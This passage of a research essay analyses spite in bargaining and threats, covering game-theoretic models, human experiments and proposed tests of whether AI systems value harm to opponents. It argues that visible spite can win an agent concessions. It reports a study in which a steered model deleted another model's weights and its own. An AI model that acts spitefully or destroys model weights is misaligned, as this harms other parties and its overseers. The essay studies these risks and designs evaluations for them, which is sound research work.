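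Fanning and Kloosterman (2017), in *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, explain this with a simpler model. Some responders refuse any split that gives the proposer more, as if they had a spite weight of 1 whenever they were behind. The rest are selfish and care only about money. If the selfish responders accepted a low offer, the proposer would conclude that anyone who refused it insists on equality, and would offer half in the next round. A patient selfish responder therefore refuses the low offer and waits for the better one. If a fifth of responders insist on equality and each round of delay reduces the value by 5 percent, the proposer's first offer is about 45 percent. If the proposer could make only one offer, they would demand everything and be refused a fifth of the time.

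In an experiment testing the prediction, 236 students divided 100 chips, and each refusal reduced the value of the chips by 5 percent. More than 92 percent of the final allocations were within 10 percent of an equal division. The clearest evidence came from sessions in which chips were worth three times as much to the proposer. There, responders earned 52 percent more when proposers could keep making offers than in the one-offer game, and proposers earned 28 percent less. The results support the reasoning about repeated offers, but they don't show whether the responders who held out were spiteful or wanted a fair deal.

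Patient proposers end up offering about what the most stubborn responder would accept, which is half the money only if the highest weight is 1. If the highest weight were 0.5, that responder would accept a third.

Repeated offers may reduce the risk of a complete breakdown, but they can cause delay instead. Kohler (2012) argues in *Incomplete Information about Social Preferences Explains Equal Division and Delay in Bargaining* that uncertainty about the other player's attitude explains both equal splits and late agreements in experiments. The proposer must also survive a refusal before making a better offer. In the even fight, a refusal starts the war, so A's only protection against a spiteful B is to demand less from the start.

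## How to tell whether spite pays the agent that has it

When A knows that B is spiteful, A demands less, so B gets better terms without fighting more often. Spite may leave B materially better off, even though B is willing to give up material payoff to hurt A. If so, any process that copies successful agents will tend to spread spite, and anyone designing an agent to bargain for them has a reason to make it spiteful.

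Only material payoff counts here. A designer will compare B's payoff with what B would have earned without spite. Under a selection process, B's success may instead depend on how its payoff compares with its rivals'. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions, because spite can reduce B's payoff while reducing its rivals' payoffs even more.

### When spiteful players finish ahead of selfish ones

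Koçkesen and colleagues compare the material payoffs of spiteful players with those of their selfish rivals. In their games, every player has the same options and the same material payoff function. Selfish players care only about their own material payoff, while spiteful players also care how it compares with the average. Spite gives a strategic advantage if every spiteful player earns strictly more than every selfish one in every equilibrium where players of the same type act alike.

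They prove that spite has this advantage in large parts of two classes of games. In games of strategic complements (strictly supermodular games), a player gains more from raising its action when others raise theirs, as when firms set prices. In games of strategic substitutes (strictly submodular games), it gains less, as when firms choose how much to produce. The conditions also depend on how many players are spiteful:

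| Class of game | Conditions with one spiteful player | Extra condition with several |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic complements | None | Either the higher action always earns more, or the lower one always does |
| Strategic substitutes | A higher action always hurts the others or always helps them, and selfish players would have no lopsided equilibrium | Whoever takes the action that is worse for the others earns more |

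The results don't apply if both types choose the same action, since they then earn the same payoff. For strategic substitutes, the proof also requires positive payoffs in equilibrium and some technical conditions, such as payoffs that change smoothly enough with each action.

With two players and strategic complements, the spiteful player earns at least as much as the selfish player in equilibrium. Suppose instead that the selfish player earned more. Its action is its best reply to the spiteful player's action, and with complements this implies that the spiteful player would earn more by copying it. Copying would also make their payoffs equal. The spiteful player would therefore want to switch, so the original actions could not be an equilibrium.

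The condition about lopsided equilibria matters for threats because a little spite may gain nothing in a confrontation that more spite would win. Koçkesen and colleagues give a game in which each player can yield or stand firm. If both yield, they get 10 each. If one stands firm, it gets 15 and the other gets 5, and if both do, they get 1 each. A player that cares only mildly about relative payoff will still yield to an opponent it expects to stand firm, so it may get 5 while the opponent gets 15. If we use a spite weight s instead, yielding to a firm opponent is worth 5 − 15s and standing firm against one is worth 1 − s. Above a weight of 2/7 (about 0.29), the spiteful player always stands firm, and a selfish opponent that knows this yields.

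### A shared fishery

*Interdependent Preference Formation* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) gives an example in which two players draw on a common resource, such as a fishery. Their efforts are x₁ and x₂, and each earns its own effort multiplied by 1 − x₁ − x₂. Two selfish players each choose an effort of 0.33. If the second player instead maximizes its squared payoff divided by the average payoff, its effort rises to 0.41, and the selfish player cuts back to 0.29 because it knows its rival will take more.

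The same equations give the payoffs, and they also cover two cases that the example leaves out:

| Case | Second player's payoff | First player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is spiteful | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| The second is spiteful, and the first knows it | 0.121 | 0.086 |
| The second is spiteful, but the first thinks it is selfish | 0.107 | 0.090 |
| Both are spiteful and know it | 0.094 | 0.094 |

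An agent whose spite is visible ends up richer than its rival and richer than it would have been without spite. If its spite is hidden, it still ends up richer than its rival, but poorer than it would have been without spite. When both players are spiteful, neither ends up ahead, and both are poorer than they would have been without spite.

Even visible spite can make its holder poorer while leaving it better off than its rival. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Two selfish firms earn 0.444 each. If one has a spite weight of 0.5, it cuts its price to hurt the other, which responds by cutting its own. The spiteful firm then earns 0.431 and the selfish one 0.416.

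Whether a designer should want spite therefore depends on how rivals respond. Koçkesen and colleagues prove that when two firms choose quantities, an owner who can publicly tie a manager's pay to relative profit will always do so to some extent. Producing slightly more than the selfish amount costs the firm almost nothing, and the rival responds by producing less, which benefits the firm. When firms choose prices instead, the rival's response hurts the firm. In their earlier paper, Koçkesen and colleagues similarly argue that a forward-looking parent may decide against raising a spiteful child, even if spiteful people outearn selfish ones, because the child's spite changes how everyone behaves and may lower the child's own income.

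Other work extends the theorem to more games. Hehenkamp (2006), in *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games*, studies games in which a player's action determines whether it earns more than its rivals. He derives conditions that characterize when spite has an advantage, shows that this can happen outside the two original classes, and applies the conditions to two-player contests for a prize. Guse and Hehenkamp (2006), in *The strategic advantage of interdependent preferences in rent-seeking contests*, find that spite always has an advantage in two-player contests. With more players, there may be an equilibrium in which the selfish players earn more if extra effort becomes increasingly effective.

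A spiteful player can also earn more than its opponent in a contest but less than it would have earned without spite. In the contest model used earlier to estimate damage, a player with a spite weight of 1 earns 0.22 and its selfish opponent earns 0.11, but each would have earned 0.25 if neither were spiteful.

### What spite is worth in bargaining

A and B have different roles in the dispute with hidden costs, so the theorem doesn't cover it and we have to calculate B's payoff directly. As before, B's cost is between 0 and 0.4, and a selfish A makes one demand. B keeps the rest of the prize if it accepts and expects 0.5 minus its cost if it refuses.

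If B is selfish, A demands 0.60 and B refuses when its cost is below 0.1, which happens a quarter of the time. The average cost in those cases is 0.05, so B's expected material payoff is

0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.4125

If B has a spite weight of 0.5 and A knows it, A demands 0.50. B still refuses only when its cost is below 0.1, so it expects

0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.4875

If B has the same weight but A doesn't believe it, A demands 0.60. B now refuses whenever its cost is below 0.25, which happens 62.5 percent of the time. Its average cost in those fights is 0.125, so it expects

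0.375 × 0.40 + 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.384

For any given demand, a selfish B chooses the option with the higher payoff. A spiteful B sometimes refuses when accepting would give it a higher payoff, so it can gain from spite only if A responds by demanding less. If A knows about the spite, it lowers its demand by 0.10, and B benefits in the three-quarters of cases that end in a settlement. B's gain of 0.075 comes entirely from A, whose payoff falls from 0.525 to 0.45. If A doesn't know, B gets no concession and turns down settlements that would have left it better off.

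Suppose A sees B's weight with some probability and otherwise assumes B is selfish. Spite then raises B's expected payoff only if that probability is above 27 percent. B would do best to be selfish while A believes B's weight is 0.5. A would then demand 0.50, and B would always accept.

Selection models also suggest that toughness in bargaining must be visible to benefit the agent that has it. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) finds that selection eliminates toughness in the ultimatum game unless the proposer can directly observe that the responder is committed to rejecting low offers. In a game where both sides make demands, toughness survives and can waste almost all of the gains from agreement. In *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004), opponents can observe toughness and adjust to it, and the population ends up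 moderately tough under a broad class of bargaining rules. The toughness in these models needn't come from spite, but like spite, it makes a refusal believable.

Efforts to encourage agreement can make toughness more profitable. Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, find that a subsidy for completed deals can make bargainers tougher, so a planner may need a larger subsidy than someone who assumed their attitudes were fixed would choose.

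Hidden spite may still spread if selection depends on relative performance. Without spite, A finishes 0.11 ahead of B on average. B's hidden spite reduces that gap to 0.03, because A loses four times as much from it as B does. Macé and colleagues warn that AI training could favor spite for this reason if it selects whichever agent scores highest against the others. They suggest selecting on absolute performance instead, which would penalize hidden spite in this example.

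### When both sides are spiteful

B's gain from spite shrinks if A is spiteful too. With weights of 0.5 on both sides, A demands 0.57 and they fight half the time. B then expects 0.417, hardly more than when neither is spiteful. This is still 0.045 more than a selfish B would expect against the same A, but the gain is 0.075 when A is selfish.

A's spite doesn't raise A's material payoff in this game. B responds to A's demand and not to A's character, so A gets the highest material payoff by making the demand a selfish agent would make. Against a selfish B, a spite weight of 0.5 lowers A's payoff from 0.525 to 0.516.

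If two agents are equally likely to be in either role and can see each other's weights, their average payoffs are:

| | Against a selfish agent | Against an agent with a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A selfish agent earns | 0.469 | 0.411 |
| An agent with a weight of 0.5 earns | 0.502 | 0.425 |

Each agent does better with spite whether or not the other has it, but both do worse when both have it than when neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Guse finds the same pattern when firms in a contest choose whether to hire spiteful managers.

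An agent that is spiteful only toward spiteful opponents could escape the dilemma. It would earn 0.425 against them, the same as they earn against each other, but 0.469 against its own kind, so a few such agents could spread through a spiteful population. This fits a more general result in *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007). The paper models agents matched at random in pairs and finds that a stable outcome must be efficient if agents can see each other's preferences. If they can't, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, so an agent can't benefit from spite by changing how others behave. For outcomes in which agents don't randomize, these conclusions mostly hold when preferences are almost perfectly visible or almost invisible. However, even slight visibility can make some wasteful outcomes unstable.

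Directing hostility at outsiders can also help spite spread. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, simulate an ultimatum game in which a spiteful strategy offers a tenth of the money but demands half. Prejudiced players offer more to their own kind and demand less from them. Once this adjustment reaches a fifth of the money, two prejudiced players with the spiteful strategy can agree while still refusing low offers from outsiders, and the proportion of spiteful players jumps. These players follow fixed rules and don't value harm, so the simulation shows how spiteful behavior can succeed but not whether a taste for harm would evolve.

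### Would an AI without spite get worse offers?

If visible spite wins concessions, removing it from an AI system could make that system easier to exploit. Macé and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal. They accept that competitors may offer worse deals to an aligned AI (one that shares human values to some extent) if it seems less spiteful. In the example, the payoff of an AI in B's position would fall from 0.4875 to 0.4125.

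They expect the effect to be fairly small because other agents will mostly underreact to the AI's degree of spite. These agents may not know what shaped its preferences, or they may have committed themselves to a way of bargaining that doesn't depend on them. We can test this reply by varying how much spite A thinks B has when B's actual weight is 0.5:

| Weight A thinks B has | A's demand | Chance of a fight | B's payoff |
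|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 62.5% | 0.384 |
| 0.11 | 0.57 | 52% | 0.4125 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 40% | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.4875 |

A selfish B that A recognizes as selfish gets a payoff of 0.4125 and fights 25 percent of the time. So if A doesn't react to B's spite at all, removing the spite raises B's payoff slightly and prevents more than half of the fights. But once A recognizes more than about a fifth of B's actual spite weight, removing the spite lowers B's payoff.

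Removing B's spite may still be worthwhile despite the loss to B. If A thinks B's weight is 0.25, removing the spite leaves B about 0.03 worse off, but it reduces the chance of a fight from 40 to 25 percent and saves the two sides 0.05 in total. If A knows B's full weight, removing the spite transfers 0.075 from B to A and prevents no fights. The objection is therefore strongest where spite does the least damage, at least when A is selfish. If A also has a weight of 0.5, removing B's visible spite reduces the chance of a fight from 50 to 40 percent.

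Macé and colleagues also argue that removing spite makes the most difference if alignment fails. The AI would then get worse offers, but people don't share its goals, so its loss is not a reason to keep it spiteful. If its opponent is an aligned AI, the transfer even benefits people. This reply is strong for an AI that is already misaligned, but developers must choose training methods before they know whether alignment will succeed. If it does succeed and the training has also made the AI less spiteful, the aligned AI may get the worse offers that the objection describes.

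Macé and colleagues also mention that spite could make aligned AIs less likely to form alliances that deter misaligned ones, which a two-party calculation leaves out. An AI might therefore gain more from allies by losing its spite than it loses to competitors. Overall, Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

### What would make the objection stronger

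The reply about underreaction would no longer work if AI systems could inspect each other's preferences, because a competitor could see that an AI had no spite and demand more. The same could happen without inspection if developers published convincing evidence that they had removed an AI's spite.

The loss could be substantial even for an AI that was never spiteful, if competitors had suspected it of spite. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to have a spite weight of 0.5 or to be selfish. A demands 0.54, and a selfish B expects a payoff of 0.462, which falls to 0.4125 if A learns that B isn't spiteful. The objection also matters more for an AI that usually responds to other agents' final demands, since spite brings no such gain to the side making the demand.

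Inspection could also give the AI a substitute for spite. If B could prove that it would refuse any demand above 0.50, a selfish A would demand exactly 0.50, because a fight is worth only 0.30 to it. B would accept, so there would be no fights, and B would get 0.50, more than the 0.4875 it gets from visible spite. Macé and colleagues want AIs to be able to punish as a deterrent without valuing the harm, but they warn that it may be hard to train an AI to carry out a punishment only because the policy was useful in advance, especially if developers have little control over its goals. An AI therefore loses the most from having its spite removed when others can read its motives but have no reason to trust its commitments.

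## How to check the argument against observed disputes and AI systems

Every calculation so far uses an assumed spite weight. To test whether people or AI systems behave as the formulas imply, we need disputes in which someone measured spite separately from the decision to fight. Court records rarely allow this, because a plaintiff who turns down a reasonable offer may be spiteful, optimistic about the verdict or badly advised. Most of the useful evidence comes from experiments with small sums of money.

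### Spite in an experimental lawsuit

In 2017 and 2021, Mill and Stäbler recruited 1,635 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. Pairs competed for 10 tokens, and the instructions never mentioned courts or lawyers. Participants chose how much to spend and how much to demand in a settlement for five levels of merit, from a very weak case (0.1) to a very strong one (0.9). They did this under the American rule, where each side pays its own costs, and under the English rule, where the loser pays for both. Participants did not learn what their opponents had done until the next day, so they could not retaliate.

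Participants then completed two measures of spite. In the Spite-Task, they chose from three lists of payments to themselves and their opponent. Two lists each let them take up to 15 points from the opponent for free, and the third let them give up 20 points to take 30. The score is the fraction they took of the 60 points available. The second measure was a questionnaire with 17 statements, including one about taking a punch so that a disliked person would receive two.

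The Spite-Task score isn't a spite weight. By the linear formula, someone with a weight barely above zero would take all 30 free points and score 0.5, but would need a weight of roughly 0.7 to score 1. The scores can rank people, and Mill and Stäbler used them to divide the participants at the median:

| Average, in tokens | Less spiteful half | More spiteful half |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, American rule | 4.24 | 5.55 |
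| Spending, English rule | 5.50 | 5.81 |
| Settlement demand, American rule | 4.62 | 5.54 |
| Settlement demand, English rule | 4.70 | 5.55 |
| Expected payoff, American rule | 3.13 | 1.14 |
| Expected payoff, English rule | 2.80 | 0.99 |

The demands bear on the claim that spite narrows the bargaining range. Under the American rule, two people from the more spiteful half together demand 11.1 tokens on average, more than the 10 available, compared with 9.2 for two people from the less spiteful half.

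The spending figures support the claim that spiteful parties do more damage once a fight begins. To calculate payoffs, Mill and Stäbler matched people on paper with others from the same half, either the less spiteful or the more spiteful. Compared with the average payoff of 5 if every pair had settled, the less spiteful pairs lost 1.87 per person under the American rule and the more spiteful pairs lost 3.86. Dividing these losses by average spending suggests that about 44 percent of the less spiteful pairs and 70 percent of the more spiteful pairs would have gone to court. These estimates are approximate because they ignore any link between what people demanded and what they spent. More frequent trials seem to account for over half of the difference in losses.

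Macé and colleagues caution that spite need not raise expected damage. These results don't contradict that, because the participants knew nothing about their opponents' spite and so couldn't make concessions in response to it.

We also can't infer a spite weight from the spending. Averaged over the five levels of merit, the model predicts spending of 1.70 under the American rule if both litigants are selfish and 3.40 if both have a weight of 1. Even the less spiteful half spent 4.24, more than either prediction. Mill and Stäbler suggest that people may enjoy winning or expect to regret losing, which would explain why spending didn't fall when a case was very strong.

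Careless answers could explain part of the pattern, since random choices look spiteful on the Spite-Task and pull demands toward the middle. In the weakest cases under the American rule, the more spiteful half demanded 4.93 on average and the other half 3.46. But in the strongest cases the more spiteful half also spent more, 6.31 compared with 5.24, which random choices would not produce. The second wave included only people who had answered the control questions correctly, and its results were similar.

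More seriously, the experiment measured spite but did not vary it. Mill and Stäbler tried to switch off social motives by matching some people with a computer, but this seems to have been too weak to work. The association remained after they controlled for risk attitudes and concern for others, but some other trait could still cause both high spite scores and aggressive litigation.

Chen and Rodrigues-Neto predicted that shifting costs to the loser would amplify the effect of spite, but the experiment found the opposite. The more spiteful half of participants spent 31 percent more than the less spiteful half under the American rule, but only 6 percent more under the English rule, which shifts costs to the loser. The less spiteful half already spent heavily under the English rule, which left less room for an increase. The experiment therefore doesn't support Chen and Rodrigues-Neto's advice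 to shift fewer costs between hostile litigants.

### Threats carried out at a loss

In *Litigation with negative expected value suits*, Deck, Pecorino and Solomon (2024) tested in a laboratory whether plaintiffs who expect to lose money at trial still go to trial after the defendant refuses to pay. A selfish plaintiff should always drop such a suit, but participants dropped theirs only three-quarters of the time. The possibility of such suits also led defendants to reject fewer of the demands that revealed a case's strength than theory predicted. We would expect this if defendants thought some plaintiffs were not bluffing.

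Guha and Lavie cite this experiment as evidence of malice, but plaintiffs might also have persisted because they misjudged their chances, liked the gamble or were angry that the defendant had turned them down. An experimenter could test for malice by raising what the trial costs the defendant without changing the plaintiff's own prospects. Malicious plaintiffs should then persist more often, while plaintiffs who misjudge their chances or like gambling have no reason to change.

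Anger at a refusal would be a form of conditional spite. Eisenkopf, Friehe and Wohlschlegel (2019), in *On the Role of Emotions in Experimental Litigation Contests*, tested whether a deliberate wrong makes people fight harder. One member of each pair could lose 100 points to the other, either because the other chose to take them or by chance. The loser could then spend between 10 and 30 points for a chance to get them back. People were angrier when the taking was deliberate, but they fought back about as often (33 of 40 victims, compared with 29 of 36 after a chance loss) and spent about the same.

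This is weaker evidence against conditional spite than it seems. Even a selfish victim would gain 19 points on average by spending about 25, so almost everyone had a reason to fight back. Spending also had little room to rise. In the version without appeals, the contest's formula implies that a victim who resents what the other side has would spend the maximum of 30 points if that resentment had any weight above 0.20, and most of those who fought back did spend 30. A better test would make fighting back lose points on average and remove the cap on spending.

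### Settlements that people turned down

In experiments reported by the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, 46 percent of the cases that went to court did so even though both sides had received offers better than the expected verdict. The center suggests that people became more emotionally committed to their positions as they made concessions. Some people may instead have been holding out for a better offer, as selfish bargainers do when they don't know each other's limits.

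Bargaining after a judgment is a cleaner test in one respect, because the parties can no longer disagree about who will win. If a homeowner has won a court order against a noisy factory and refuses a payment worth more to them than quiet, optimism about the verdict can't explain the refusal. Eisenkopf and colleagues cite Ward Farnsworth's 1999 interviews with lawyers to support the view that emotions drive litigation. Interviews about such bargaining can reveal hostility that court records omit. But a homeowner may also refuse because they think some rights shouldn't be for sale, and a lawyer can only report what a client seemed to feel.

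### How spiteful people are

In *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, Jeon and Mago (2026) review experiments that remove most reasons to do harm other than spite. In a joy-of-destruction game, two anonymous people with equal expected earnings can each destroy some of the other's money for no gain. In a one-shot version, destroying money cost a fifth of the amount destroyed, so a person who cared only about the two payoffs would need a spite weight of at least 0.2 to do it. Ten percent of participants destroyed money when the victim would know who was responsible, and 25.8 percent did when the victim might blame chance.

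Some people who destroyed money were reacting to harm they expected to suffer. More than half of those who did so in the hidden version expected the other person to do the same. That motive disappears when only one person can do harm, and in four such experiments the destruction rates were zero, 4, 11 and 15.5 percent. Fear is even stronger when striking first disables the opponent. In one game of this kind, 77.8 percent struck when both players could, but nobody did when only one player could.

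Circumstances also affect how often people destroy money. In studies covering more than 10,000 people, the rate rose from about 4 to 13 percent when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to them. Among herders in southern Namibia, 40 percent destroyed money in areas with poor grazing and 23 percent in better areas. A weight measured in one setting may therefore poorly predict the same person's behavior in another.

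Estimates from bargaining games are higher. Levine, for example, gave his middle group a weight of 0.43. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes typical human values for a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike having less than someone else (with strength α, typically 0.6 to 1.0) and also dislike having more (with strength β, typically 0.2 to 0.3). When A is behind, the model reduces to Grieco's formula with α in place of k, so the spite weight is α/(1 + α), or 0.375 to 0.5, with Levine's figure in the middle. When A is ahead, however, its utility is (1 − β)m_A + βm_B, so it would give up 0.25 to 0.43 units of its own payoff to give B one unit more.

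Two people with weights of 0.5 have a product of 0.25, far below 1, the value at which a freely divisible dispute has no settlement. But a threatener with a weight of 0.43 may still refuse payment if the threatened harm is large enough. In the earlier example, with a cost of 1 and a concession limit of 4, this threatener would accept payment instead of doing harm of 10, where the threshold is 0.83, but not instead of doing harm of 100, where it is about 0.05.

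That forecast assumes that the threatener stays spiteful when it is ahead. A person who fits Fehr and Schmidt's model and starts level with the victim would never carry out either threat, because doing so costs money and creates an inequality they dislike. Levine's model and Fehr and Schmidt's can therefore explain the same refusals but differ on whether the people who refuse would be dangerous when they make threats. To decide between the models, we would have to see whether people pay to harm someone who already has less than they do.

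An average near zero can also hide a small minority of very spiteful people, who matter most here. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) estimates people's concern for another's payoff separately from envy and guilt, and its average for 73 participants is about +0.05, or slightly kind. It warns that repeated play may have made them look more cooperative than they would be with someone they would never meet again.

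All of these weights come from choices about small sums of money. To use one in a dispute over territory or a child, we first have to express B's loss in the same unit as A's sacrifice. Otherwise, applying a laboratory weight of 0.43 to a loss measured in lives or years would be meaningless.

### What is known about language models

In early tests, language models were more accommodating than people. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), every model except DeepSeek accepted smaller offers than people do in the ultimatum game, and GPT accepted as little as $1 in all 100 simulations. Accepting $1 out of $10 would rule out a fixed spite weight above 0.11, and accepting $1 from a larger pot would rule out smaller weights too. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models tended to make concessions and seek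 acceptance, while people insisted more on fair exchange. These were older models, and a model trained to be agreeable may behave differently when told to win.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* estimates α and β for the models themselves, using ultimatum games with pots of 2 to 10 and repeating each setting 100 times. It estimates α from the offers that a model refuses, which is close to what we need. It estimates β from the average offer, but a model may offer more to avoid refusal rather than out of guilt about having more.

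The terms of a negotiated deal are even less reliable evidence. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that language models could work out what the other side wanted but often failed to use that knowledge. The models' final agreements depended more on the opening offers than on how much each side valued the items. An analyst who inferred a spite weight from such a deal might only be measuring the effect of the opening offers.

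In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) deal with this problem by estimating preferences and mistakes together. They gave models 24 descriptions of what to value and had them play three games about shared resources. They estimated how much weight each model put on its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, using a method that allows for short-sighted planning, repeated choices and random lapses. Preferences measured with 15 standard tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but a model of behavior fitted to one game did help predict the others. So a questionnaire about spite might be a poor guide to how an AI system would bargain. As it stands, their method cannot detect a general wish to harm others, because it restricts the weight on others' payoffs to values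 between 0 and 1.

*The Pain Axis* (2026) gave a model opportunities to do harm without losing anything itself. Without intervention, the model never chose to delete another model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) over doing nothing. When the researchers pushed its internal activity in a direction associated with pain, it deleted them 58 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a random direction. The pain direction also made it delete its own weights 75 percent of the time, which looks more like general destructiveness than spite. The result without intervention is mildly reassuring, since any positive spite weight should make harm attractive when the model loses nothing by it. But a model with a firm rule against deleting things would pass this test whether or not it was spiteful.

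A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that estimates how much weight a language model puts on another party's losses when it makes or receives a threat.

### What a test of an AI system must vary

Existing punishment games could be adapted to check the argument against AI systems. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model that has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing can give up 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's. Because this ratio is fixed, each choice shows only whether the model would give up one point for every five the partner loses, not why.

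*Outraged AI* (2025) concludes that models put emotion ahead of their own losses when they enforce fairness. In its experiment, one player divides 30 points with another, and a model watching them can reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up a set number of its own 10 points, which varies from 0 to 9. Punishment destroys whatever the divider kept, so it does more harm when the division is more unfair. A model that punishes greedy dividers more often could therefore be reacting to the greed or to the chance to do more harm.

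To separate spite from retaliation as a means to an end, an evaluator has to vary the cost, the harm and the possibility of later benefits independently. Let G be the benefit that a system expects from being known to punish, and J its satisfaction from the act of punishing, however much damage it does. Jeon and Mago's framework makes a similar distinction between enjoying the act and enjoying the damage. The most that the system will pay to do harm h is then

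s_A h + G + J

The evaluator can find this amount by raising the cost until the system stops. Four systems with different motives would all pay up to 3 for harm of 10 when future rounds are possible, but the other two conditions tell them apart:

| Motive | Harm of 10, future rounds possible | Harm of 20, future rounds possible | Harm of 20, final secret round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite weight of 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
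| Satisfaction of 3 from the act of punishing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reputation for punishing, worth 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Reputation worth 0.3 per unit of harm | 3 | 6 | 0 |

A test for spite has to vary how much harm the system can do, and it has to do so in a final round. If only the harm varies, the system may be punishing to build a reputation that grows with the damage. A final round with a single level of harm can't distinguish spite from a taste for punishing regardless of the harm done. The system also has to believe that the round is final. The evaluator can check this by offering it a chance to pay for a better reputation in the same round. If it pays, it still expects future interactions.

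Several other comparisons would rule out explanations that complicate the human experiments. Letting only the tested system do harm removes fear as a motive. Giving it more than its opponent from the start removes envy and most concerns about fairness. Adding an option to give up the same number of points without affecting the opponent shows how often it wastes points by mistake. The evaluator should also run a version that counts the opponent's points in units a hundred times smaller and states the conversion. If the system's choices change, it is responding to the size of the numbers instead of what the points are worth.

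To test threats, the evaluator should give the system the same option to harm its opponent after the opponent refuses a demand, after it complies, and when no one has made a demand. A system that gives up some of its own payoff to do harm only after a refusal has conditional spite, and its promise not to harm an opponent who complies may be believable. If it gives up the same amount in all three cases, it has no reason to keep that promise.

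The range of exchange rates between points given up and points destroyed also matters. If the system must give up one point for every five it destroys, a test can't detect a spite weight below 0.2, yet a weight of about 0.05 was enough to rule out any affordable payment when the harm was 100. To detect a weight that small, the test must let the system destroy at least 20 points for each point it gives up. Letting it destroy points without giving any up would reveal even smaller weights, but not how large they are.
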